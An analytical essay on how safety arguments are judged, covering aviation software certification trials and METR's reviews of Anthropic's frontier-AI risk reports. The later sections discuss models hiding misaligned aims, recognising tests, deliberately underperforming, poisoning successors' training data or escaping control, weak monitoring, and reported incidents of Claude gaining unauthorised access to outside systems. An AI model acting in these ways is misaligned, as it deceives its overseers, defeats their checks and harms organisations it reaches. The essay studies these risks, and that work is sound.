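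In the same thread, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, civil aviation's designated engineers don't suffer badly from it. The FAA authorises these engineers to approve technical work on its behalf, and some of them work for the manufacturer. Ladkin assumes that they avoid serious bias, which would need evidence. Even if he is right, they mostly work within a prescriptive system, so their good judgment would fit Leveson's view that fixed processes protect people from bias.

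Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply at more length in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of safety cases, but add that most other safety activities haven't been shown to be effective either. The lack of evidence for other activities doesn't show that safety cases work, but it is relevant to a regulator choosing between safety cases and an alternative.

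The disagreement is partly about what applicants should have to prove. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", so that authors would start with the dangers. The search for defeaters has a similar purpose. Either could help, but a team that already thinks its aircraft is safe could fill in a risk case as carelessly as a safety case.

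### Do prescriptive standards work any better?

Graydon and Holloway report in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that there is "little compelling evidence" that standards for safety-critical software are effective overall. So even if arguments invite bias and reviewers miss flaws, a certifier would not clearly do better by relying on a standard such as DO-178C instead.

The obvious objection is that airliner software has an excellent safety record. They give several reasons why this doesn't settle the matter:

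- Careful developers might produce safe software whether or not they followed the standard. Some participants in a workshop they held in 2014 thought the best teams would carry on much as before without one.
- Accidents are so rare that few applications have enough service history to measure their frequency.
- Engineers have used several editions of the standards, and there are stories of lenient assessors, so "following the standard" may have meant different things on different projects.
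- A standard that suited older systems may suit more complex or autonomous ones less well.

The safety record is still some evidence for DO-178C, since decades of flying would probably have revealed it if the standard regularly let through dangerous software. For ordinary flight software, a certifier has better grounds for trusting the standard, together with the people and habits around it, than for trusting a new kind of argument.

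The "unplanned experiment" in the title is already under way in the industry. Developers build software to a standard, certifiers approve it, and everyone finds out later whether it was safe. Few people collect the right data along the way, so the experiment is unlikely to show whether the standard worked. Graydon and Holloway set out choices that researchers would have to make, starting with what "works" means, rather than proposing a single trial to replace it. The right-hand column gives examples of what a study might measure.

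| A standard works if it... | A study might measure |
|---|---|
| limits the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct | How many dangerous faults turn up after approval |
| prevents particular mistakes | Whether software misses fewer deadlines after a new edition addresses them |
| makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Whether teams work better after learning the standard |
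| gives certifiers a means of demanding safer designs | How often certifiers obtain a safer design by withholding approval |

Researchers must then decide whether to study the standard's text, how companies apply it, or a common "recipe" of techniques that satisfies it. Anyone can buy the text, but it may not predict what companies do. Company records would show that, but firms are reluctant to share them because they worry about competitors and lawsuits. A recipe can be tested even where no standard requires it, though the results leave out any benefit of knowing that an outside certifier will check the work.

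Graydon and Holloway compare three sources of data. Historical records cover far more hours of use than any test. Surveys are easier to run, but they capture only what people know or believe. Experiments on human performance can establish causes. For example, researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many of them reviewers find. But professionals rarely have time to take part. They therefore suggest that standards committees define success in terms researchers can test, that a trusted broker collect and anonymise company data, and that employers let staff volunteer as experimental subjects.

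Two proposals from the workshop would test assessors directly. One was to survey them to find out whether they interpret the same objective identically. This matters because a list of fixed objectives gives consistent results only if assessors read it in the same way. The other, by Holloway and Johnson, was to investigate whether safety assessors have the skills and education to assess the arguments that some standards require.

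An experiment with planted flaws could also measure how often reviewers accept bad arguments. It would need to include sound arguments too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never accept a bad one. It would also have to be fairly large. If reviewers accepted 3 of 20 flawed arguments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

### What might make reviewers more reliable

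The evidence best supports adding a second independent reader. In Greenwell and colleagues' study, adding reviewer B to reviewer A raised the number of flaws found from 15 to 29 in one case and from 10 to 14 in another, although many of the extra flaws in the first case were repeats. The readers should write down their objections before they talk to each other, because otherwise the second may look only where the first has already looked.

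Extra reviewers help much less when they share a mistaken belief, just as extra versions of a program help less when they fail on the same inputs. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case and the people who should have challenged it shared the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, so the chance that all of them would miss the fire hazard was probably not much lower than the chance that one would. A certifier should therefore look for reviewers with different training and employers, including at least one whose job is to find reasons to refuse certification.

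The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *The Nimrod Review*, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, credits the review with far-reaching improvements in safety, but it is describing reforms to its own organisation. Accidents like the loss of XV230 are also so rare that even a decade without one would be weak evidence that safety cases had improved. The main argument for independence is that it removes an obvious conflict of interest, which seems reason enough to require it.

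The evidence that training helps is weaker. Reviewer A knew more about logic and argument than reviewer B and found a wider variety of fallacies, but that compares only two people. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation nevertheless gives its inspectors a guide with appendices on common problems in safety cases and on the traps that the Nimrod review identified, and a British military manual has a chapter on the same subject. Such guides probably help inspectors recognise problems like Nimrod's. A certifier could measure how much they help by giving trainees a few arguments with known flaws before and after training, including some flaws that the training doesn't cover.

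## What did trials on aircraft systems show?

The published trials of the Overarching Properties are case studies rather than experiments with planted flaws. In each one, engineers choose a system, write an argument that it has the three properties, and report what was difficult. Daw and Holloway list fourteen, including the RESSAC drone and the auxiliary power unit. Six concern ordinary software, three concern tools for producing software, and five concern machine learning. The studies are most useful for finding out which premises are hard to support, and much less useful for judging whether a certifier would notice a bad argument.

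### Two trials on conventional software

SAFEGUARD is a NASA system that monitors and enforces limits set before a drone's flight, such as speed limits, altitude limits and areas the drone must avoid (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, *SAFEGUARD*). In 2021 Mallory Graydon of NASA and a colleague, Cronin, wrote an argument that the existing system had all three properties.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) summarise that argument in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*. SAFEGUARD is a level C system. The argument for Innocuity reuses existing DO-178C records for some of SAFEGUARD's components, such as the operating system. An operating system does far more than a geofence needs, so most of it falls under Innocuity. Examining it all again would be wasteful, but the certifier would still have to check that the records cover how this drone uses the operating system.

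Arguing for a finished system is easier than arguing for a planned one, because the writers know what evidence exists and can choose claims to fit it. The SAFEGUARD trial also shows only that somebody could write an argument for a system its makers already trusted. A harder test would have been to write the same argument for a version with a known fault, such as an altitude limit that fails in one corner of the permitted area, and see where the argument broke down.

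Daw and colleagues dealt with planning in their 2021 industrial study. Their example was on-board software that predicts how a drone will move, so that the collision-avoidance system can steer it safely. Engineers already had an accurate model for use on the ground, but it needed too much memory and its running time was unpredictable. The on-board version is somewhat less accurate so that it can produce its answers on time.

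DO-178C is poorly suited to such software because it calls for detailed requirements for intermediate steps whose values don't matter as long as the final prediction is close enough. Daw and colleagues therefore proposed using the Overarching Properties for this one component and existing standards for everything else.

Under this process, the applicant first submits a complete argument without the evidence, naming only the type of document that will support each premise. The certifier replies with objections, and the two sides continue until they agree. At the end of the project, the applicant submits the final argument with the evidence, and the certifier can object again. This process would make the applicant less likely to pay for tests that the certifier won't accept.

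In the drone argument, the ground model is the standard for judging the on-board version. The applicant claims under Intent that the ground model is highly accurate and states how far the on-board version may depart from it, then measures the difference under Correctness. If an output falls outside a cautious margin, the applicant must show that the drone would still steer safely.

If the ground model mispredicts how the drone behaves in strong gusts, the on-board version could reproduce the error and still pass every comparison. Daw and colleagues expect reviewers to doubt the ground model and include a supporting argument about calibrating it with data from real drones. But they define "highly accurate" without giving a number, which a reviewer would need to decide whether the calibration data are good enough.

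For Innocuity, they first assumed that the software did nothing beyond its specification, then looked for defeaters and turned them into premises. One defeater was that the calculation might become unstable because it moves forward in small steps. The applicant addresses this by adding stability to the specification and testing for it.

Another premise covers "open problems", which are places where the finished software doesn't fully meet its specification. Daw and colleagues give the example of a response that is slower than expected. In their scheme, the safety assessment must show that each open problem has no unacceptable impact. That is normal engineering practice, but the specification requires a timely response, so a slow one is a failure of Correctness. Treating it under Innocuity changes the question from whether the software does what it should to whether the shortfall matters.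 The applicant should instead change the specification openly, so that the stakeholders can object.

One specialist in argument and one experienced certification engineer did most of the writing. FAA staff contributed to the research, but Daw and colleagues say they studied how to create arguments, not how to evaluate them. They also warn that so much freedom could overwhelm certifiers, and suggest building a library of approved argument patterns. The library would restore some of the repeatability of an approved list, but only for systems similar to those the patterns came from.

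### Why accounts of the battery monitor differ

The FAA then sponsored a team led by GE, the engine manufacturer, to apply the properties to machine learning. Paul and colleagues chose a backup power supply that runs an aircraft's flight data recorder for ten minutes after the main power fails. Two small neural networks estimate how worn the battery is and how much charge it has left. Better estimates would avoid some unnecessary charging and discharging, so the battery would need maintenance less often. The system is level D because the effects of a failure are minor.

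The team wrote a general argument for any component of this kind, then adapted it to the battery monitor.

| Property | What the premises require |
|---|---|
| Intent | A1: The requirements cover every relevant constraint from the stakeholders. A2: Somebody can verify the requirements. A3: The development data contain no malicious inputs. A4: Something deals with inputs outside the networks' intended range. |
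| Correctness | B1: The developers used the intended data. B2: The test data represent the foreseeable operating conditions. B3 and B4: The component satisfies its requirements on those data. B5: It copes with abnormal inputs. |
| Innocuity | C1: The safety assessment identifies every way the component could contribute to harm. C2: The requirements deal with all of them. |

Daw and Holloway report that the study established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data were not fully representative. The GE team gives a more favourable account in a later paper, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The team says its level D work showed that the approach was viable, with arguments that "sufficiently considered all safety risks". Both accounts cite the same 2024 conference paper by Paul and colleagues.

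The two sides are mostly judging different things. In the 2023 report, Paul and colleagues looked for premises that would be sufficient *if* they were true. They suggested how a reviewer might check each premise and marked in their diagrams the claims for which they had produced no evidence. They also conceded that B2 may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously, as a battery's temperature and current do.

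A template can therefore be viable even though nobody has shown that a particular battery monitor satisfies it. Daw and Holloway describe the monitor itself, which is what a certifier has to decide about. For that decision, their account is the better guide, and the claim to have sufficiently considered all safety risks is too strong.

The data in the 2023 report came from laboratory tests of four batteries. The team trained the charge network on one battery and tested its predictions against the other three. Even if the network did well on all three, that wouldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it does badly on most batteries. If it did badly on 63% of batteries, it would still do well on all of three chosen at random about 5% of the time (0.37³). Each battery went through many cycles, but more cycles from the same battery reveal little about other batteries.

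It's also odd that Innocuity could succeed when Correctness did not. In the 2023 argument, C2 requires only that suitable requirements exist, and the team reasons that no harm can follow *if* the component meets them. Correctness covers whether it does. A reviewer could therefore accept C1 and C2 and mark Innocuity as established before anyone had shown that the component meets the requirements meant to prevent harm.

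The battery study is also an example of grading an argument by leaving out claims. Ordinary level D software doesn't need a check of its detailed low-level requirements. Paul and colleagues treated the development data as equivalent to those requirements, so they dropped A3 and B1.

The comparison is weak because reviewers of ordinary software can still read the code and compare it with the high-level requirements. They can't do this with the thousands of numbers inside a neural network, so tests have to reveal anything that went wrong in training. Yet the team had added A3 because tests may not reveal the effect of a malicious input. Paul and colleagues themselves would like to stop relying on DO-178C to decide which premises apply at each level.

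### Three systems and three standards of truth

In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) wrote assurance arguments for three publicly available applications. The arguments had some features in common, but the strategy depended heavily on the technology and its use. They used defeaters to record the remaining doubts about each argument. Daw and Holloway describe the systems and their main support.

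| System | What it does | What the argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | Guides an aircraft to a runway from camera images | Quality of the training data, performance measures and detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Collision avoidance | Reproduces a table of manoeuvres that engineers had already validated | Mathematical verification, plus safety nets that operate during flight |
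| Engine monitoring | Tracks an engine's health with the help of a digital twin, a simulation of the engine | The model's behaviour and evidence about transferring what it learned to a new setting |

The collision-avoidance network has a great advantage because the table gives the right answers. A reviewer can compare the network's outputs with the table and concentrate on situations between the table's entries. The drone's on-board model had the same advantage because engineers could check it against the ground model. No comparable reference gives the right output for every image a landing camera might take. For the engine monitor, the twin can supply answers, but the applicant must also show that the twin matches a real engine.

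How hard it is to show Correctness may therefore depend more on whether there is an independent specification of the right behaviour than on whether the system learned its behaviour. This pattern is plausible, but three examples are too few to establish it.

Späth and colleagues also hope that certifiers could compare the methods that different applicants propose for similar technology and identify the best ones. Their examples don't test this, because the three systems are so different. To test it, two teams would have to write arguments for the same landing system without seeing each other's work.

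### A level A system for staying on the runway

The GE team's 2026 study is the most demanding of these trials. It involves a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the middle of the runway after touchdown. The team assumes the system is level A because a steering error at landing speed could be catastrophic.

The team scored four candidates before choosing this one. It gave a weight of 9 to whether the results could be published, 1 to how dangerous a failure would be, and 0 to how much verification evidence already existed. Those weights suit a study of how to structure an argument, but they made the study unlikely to show whether the evidence for a level A system could ever be good enough.

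Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each send images to a separate perception unit. In each unit, an input filter blocks images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team considers one version in which a pilot can take over and another with no human supervision.

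Researchers trained the small public network on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator. They used one model of aircraft, one runway and one camera on the right wing, and reduced each image to 128 brightness values. On separate test images, the network's error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 for morning, afternoon and cloudy scenes, but 15.7 for night scenes.

The argument keeps the structure of the battery argument, with changes for the greater danger:

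- **Intent.** The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The development data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. Nobody may use the network outside the scope of what the stakeholders want.
- **Correctness.** The training process and the test data must meet set conditions. The applicant must then verify the network twice against the test data, once after training and once on the computer that will run it, or a suitable substitute.
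- **Innocuity.** The safety assessment must identify every failure condition of the component. Requirements on the component, or on the system that receives its output, must deal with each one.

The team also requires the development data and the final test data to be logically independent. Otherwise, the developers could tune the network to do well on the test, and a good score would mean much less.

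A reviewer could reject the sample requirements under Intent without looking at any test results. They require each unit to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but not the distance from the centreline, which the flight management system also needs. They also don't specify how accurate the angle must be, so a unit that was always ten degrees out would satisfy them. Another requirement is that the training data include all *known* variations that can affect the output, which is easy to satisfy if nobody has searched thoroughly for them. The team describes this last requirement as notional and leaves its quality outside the study. Even so, the example shows that a sound template can be applied to a specification that no certifier should accept.

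### Why part of the burden moved downstream

In the battery argument, the component's own requirements had to deal with every failure condition. This could not work for the runway system, because no set of images can include every combination of light, weather, worn paint and viewing angle that the cameras may see. Eventually a unit will receive an image that looks normal but differs from anything in its training data, and the unit may return the wrong position.

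The filter won't block such an image because it looks normal, and the unit has no other information that would reveal the mistake. The GE team regards an occasional wrong answer as acceptable behaviour for a learned model, but still classes it as a failure condition because it could steer the aircraft off the runway.

No requirement on the unit can prevent this, so the team changed C2 to let a downstream component, in this case the flight management system, handle the failure. The design has three perception units so that this system can compare a wrong answer with others. Under a new requirement, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The team calls redundancy a simple illustration and says there are other ways to catch such mistakes.

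### Does the Innocuity argument work?

From these premises, the team concludes "by contradiction" that no part of the component can lead to an unacceptable impact. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A failure condition is any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition.
3. Requirements on the component or the downstream system mitigate every failure condition identified.
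4. Therefore, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

This is close to the deductive form that Rushby recommends. If some part could cause harm, its behaviour would be a failure condition, so the assessment would have found it and a requirement would have dealt with it. One missing premise is that the finished systems meet those requirements. The team reasonably leaves this to Correctness and to separate verification of the downstream system, but the certifier can't accept the conclusion until both are complete.

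Step 2 is much harder to accept. In a footnote, the team concedes that it is hard to prove mathematically that anyone has identified all possible failure conditions of such a system in the real world. It also says that its own list is not exhaustive and that other failure conditions remain unidentified. Step 2 is therefore false for the runway system as the team assessed it, and the argument doesn't establish Innocuity. The phrase "by contradiction" suggests mathematical certainty, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the claim that the list is complete.

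An applicant could make step 2 more believable by listing failures by their effect on the output instead of by their cause. Nobody can list every pattern of glare that might confuse a network, but a unit that sends two numbers can only send acceptable numbers, send unacceptable ones, send them at the wrong time or send nothing. The team's failure conditions for the perception units, loss of data and misleading data, already come close to this. A reviewer could check that such a list is complete, except for effects that don't pass through the output, such as a unit overheating or disrupting other equipment.

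Step 3 then becomes the difficult one, because the flight management system has to cope with unacceptable numbers whatever their cause. The requirement for an announcement is not enough, because it applies only when all three inputs disagree, and glare could make two units report the same wrong position. If the flight management system follows the majority, it will also ignore the one unit that is right.

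The study considers only one trained network, so the three units presumably share its weaknesses, such as lower accuracy at night. Suppose each unit gives a dangerously wrong answer on 1 landing in 1,000. If the units fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on about 3 landings in a million. If 5% of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as darkness, that cause alone will make them all wrong on 50 landings in a million. Even with independent failures, each unit could be wrong on at most about 1 landing in 55,000 if two or more are to be wrong together on no more than 1 in a billion.

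Noticing the failure may not prevent an accident either. The team rates the *loss* of steering as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering. The announcement gives a pilot a chance to take over, but for the version without a pilot, the requirement doesn't specify what the aircraft should do next. The length of a cycle matters too. If each cycle lasted one second, matching the simulator's one image per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 300 metres in the ten cycles before the announcement.

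The team ends with a list of unsolved problems, several of which concern premises of its own argument. It asks how to define an abnormal image so that the filter can work, how to test whether data are representative, how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to detect failures during operation. Until somebody solves these problems for a particular system, its certifier would know what to ask for but have little basis for judging the answers.

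### Have the FAA and EASA accepted such arguments?

Neither authority appears to have adopted the Overarching Properties as a standard means of compliance. Holloway's 2019 memorandum defining them "does not constitute official guidance". In 2021 Daw and colleagues hoped the FAA might eventually issue a circular recognising them, as it had for DO-178C. The GE team's July 2026 runway report still said that the FAA and NASA were considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance. The FAA sponsored that report, but a notice at the front says it is not FAA policy.

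According to the GE team, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours existing standards where appropriate and possible. The hybrid approach fits this policy because it uses the new kind of argument only for the parts that the standards handle badly. An applicant needn't wait for a circular, but without one it has to persuade the authority from scratch.

EASA is developing more specific guidance for machine learning. The March 2024 edition of its concept paper covers matters such as learning assurance and how far people can understand a system's outputs. It extends to systems that make decisions under human oversight, but not to the version of the runway system that has no human supervisor. Kirov notes in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* that ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still in development in 2026. If regulators recognise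 that standard, applicants with learned systems may have less need to write their own assurance arguments, at least for the types of system it covers.

None of these trials ended with a certifier approving a product because of an Overarching Properties argument. Daw and Holloway say that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully, but they don't report an approval for any of the fourteen case studies. Paul and colleagues call SAFEGUARD an already certified system. If it was, the approval came before the argument, so it can't have depended on it.

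There is no public example in which an applicant submitted an argument based on the properties, a certifier tested it and the product then went into service. An unpublished one may exist, since companies don't publish every certification decision. The closest case may be QGen, a tool that generates software. In 2021 Daw and colleagues reported that Collins Aerospace and AdaCore were using the properties in a project to qualify QGen at the strictest level for tools, with FAA oversight. Approving a tool would still be a smaller step than approving a system that flies.

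## How have safety arguments for frontier AI models been judged?

None of the aircraft trials ended with a decision about a product. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, regularly decide whether to use or release a model, and some now publish safety arguments. The developer both writes the argument and makes the decision, so this isn't certification. An outside reviewer can criticise the argument but cannot refuse approval.

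The fullest public record covers METR's reviews of risk arguments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, published at least five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend while doing important work, such as the company's own research. The argument mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

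Anthropic supports the conclusion with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
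5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are *somewhat* likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3.
7. The list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 7 resembles the side-claims in Assurance 2.0, because the other claims can't support the conclusion if Anthropic has overlooked a threat. The safeguards in claims 5 and 6 include reviews of code changes, restrictions on what the models can access, and software that searches records of the models' work for bad behaviour.

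Claim 3 has four lines of support: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and an alignment assessment, in which testers look for signs of misalignment. Anthropic thinks two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". It reaches "very unlikely" only by combining all four.

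As with the horn box's cold test, a pass is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose the chance of severe hidden misalignment, based on earlier models, is 15%, and a well-behaved model always passes the assessment. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If it can recognise tests and would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 12%. These figures are invented, but Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

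### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

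These two verdicts are compatible because this kind of catastrophe requires a model capable of causing it, a misaligned aim and a failure of the safeguards. Strong evidence that one of these is unlikely can therefore support the conclusion even when the evidence about the others is weak. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the model is capable enough, a reviewer could reject all the evidence about its aims and the safeguards, assume the worst about both, and still conclude that the risk is at most 2%.

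Agreement that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a disaster doesn't last. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, this argument no longer gives a useful bound on the risk, even if the evidence about alignment is just as good as before. A certifier who approves a model mainly on these grounds should therefore state what level of capability would end the approval.

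Evidence about capability also depends partly on alignment, since a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on tests. Anthropic argued in 2025 that this would rarely help a model, because the company would then give it less important work. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), saying that a model might hide its abilities to wait for a better opportunity or to mislead researchers about longer-term trends.

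Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who tested claims 5 and 6 using only the public version would therefore have been too confident in them. Companies often have good reasons to withhold details, but a certifier should at least ask whether the missing material would strengthen or weaken the argument.

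Other evidence from 2026 gives reason to doubt the monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

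Anthropic noticed while gathering material for METR that that search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of its accuracy. A search that catches each incident only 47% of the time would catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. Planting incidents for the search to find would be a better test, and reviewers could be tested the same way with planted flaws.

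### METR's review a year earlier

The 2025 review concerned an argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping from the company's control. They also made three general claims:

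- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For each major claim in Anthropic's report, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR found no critical issues, meaning issues serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

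The most serious objections concerned hidden misalignment. Anthropic relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to reveal bad intentions. METR replied that a model might have misaligned aims without needing to write about them, especially if training had penalised it for doing so. It might also learn to recognise a test without any written reasoning. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limits of what Opus 4 could do, so its 2025 verdict already depended a lot on capability.

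METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR's own assessment would depend on. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who tested only the logic would have missed this problem, which was a doubtful premise in otherwise good reasoning.

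METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. The review took about ten weeks and was unusually thorough, but some of its premises still depended on Anthropic's own statements.

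In its verdict, METR agrees in one place that the risk is "low" and in another that it is "very low", and says the evidence is rigorous enough to show that it is "low". Anthropic's 2026 report treats these as different ratings, so a certifier would need a definition of each before deciding which one the evidence had established.

### Did METR's standard change?

In 2025 METR thought the evidence, taken together, was rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. In later reviews, METR distinguished more clearly between agreeing with a conclusion and finding that the report had established it.

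METR most explicitly separated its judgment of a conclusion from its judgment of the argument for it in May 2026, when it assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

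The absence of reported disasters is a reasonable basis for an opinion about a model already in use. A certifier cannot rely on it, because they have to decide before the model is used.

| Review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Did METR agree? | Did METR think the report showed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Yes | Yes, despite three significant issues |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Yes, using later evidence | No |
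| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Yes, as a best guess based mainly on limited capability | No, if it had to rule out misalignment confidently |

METR's apparent increase in strictness in the table may partly reflect changes in the review process and the models. In 2025 METR exchanged questions and drafts with Anthropic for weeks. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their 2026 review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they had less chance to get gaps filled. The models had also become more capable, so Anthropic could rely less on a model's failure at tasks longer than tens of minutes and had to rely more on evidence about alignment.

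The doubts about that evidence had hardly changed. When METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its main disagreement was again about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, given that models may recognise tests. This is consistent with METR applying a fairly steady standard to a harder case. To show whether its standard had changed, METR would have to grade the same report under both sets of conditions.

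### What the reviewer may see and publish

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Still, a reviewer who knows the applicant can block publication may write more cautiously, and readers cannot check whether METR did.

The terms then improved. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

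Greater access did not make the resulting argument easier for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

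A reader of that assessment therefore gets a conclusion and a description of the missing premises, and must trust METR's judgment for the rest. This matters because the judgments were close. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A second reviewer with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, and only someone with access to that evidence could check.

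METR has also tried assessing risk without starting from a developer's argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. With this approach, the reviewer decides what to look for, which partly addresses Leveson's worry that applicants choose favourable evidence. The developers still supplied much of the information, so the reviewer also needs a way to check it.

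### Assurance 2.0 applied to an AI model

METR gives most of its verdicts in words. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a verdict, using a safety case about computer crime. Its top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is supported by the claims that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an *inability argument*, meaning that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm. METR's agreement in October rested mainly on the same kind of reasoning.

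Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster may predict sunshine and also know that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer can have little confidence in a strong claim, such as "there is no cyber risk", and more confidence in a weaker claim about the probability of a given amount of damage. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" weakened its claim. A certifier therefore cannot interpret a confidence figure without knowing the exact claim it belongs to.

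Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a fragment of the case with seven components, all of them necessary. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that anyone could reach that figure for judgments about uncertain future events. They leave open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

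Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the initial probabilities with a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. In their version, language models replace the experts, so another team can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. That would address some of the complaints about opaque judgment, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Several copies of one model, or several models trained on similar text, may also make the same mistake. The same concern applies to the section of Anthropic's August report in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

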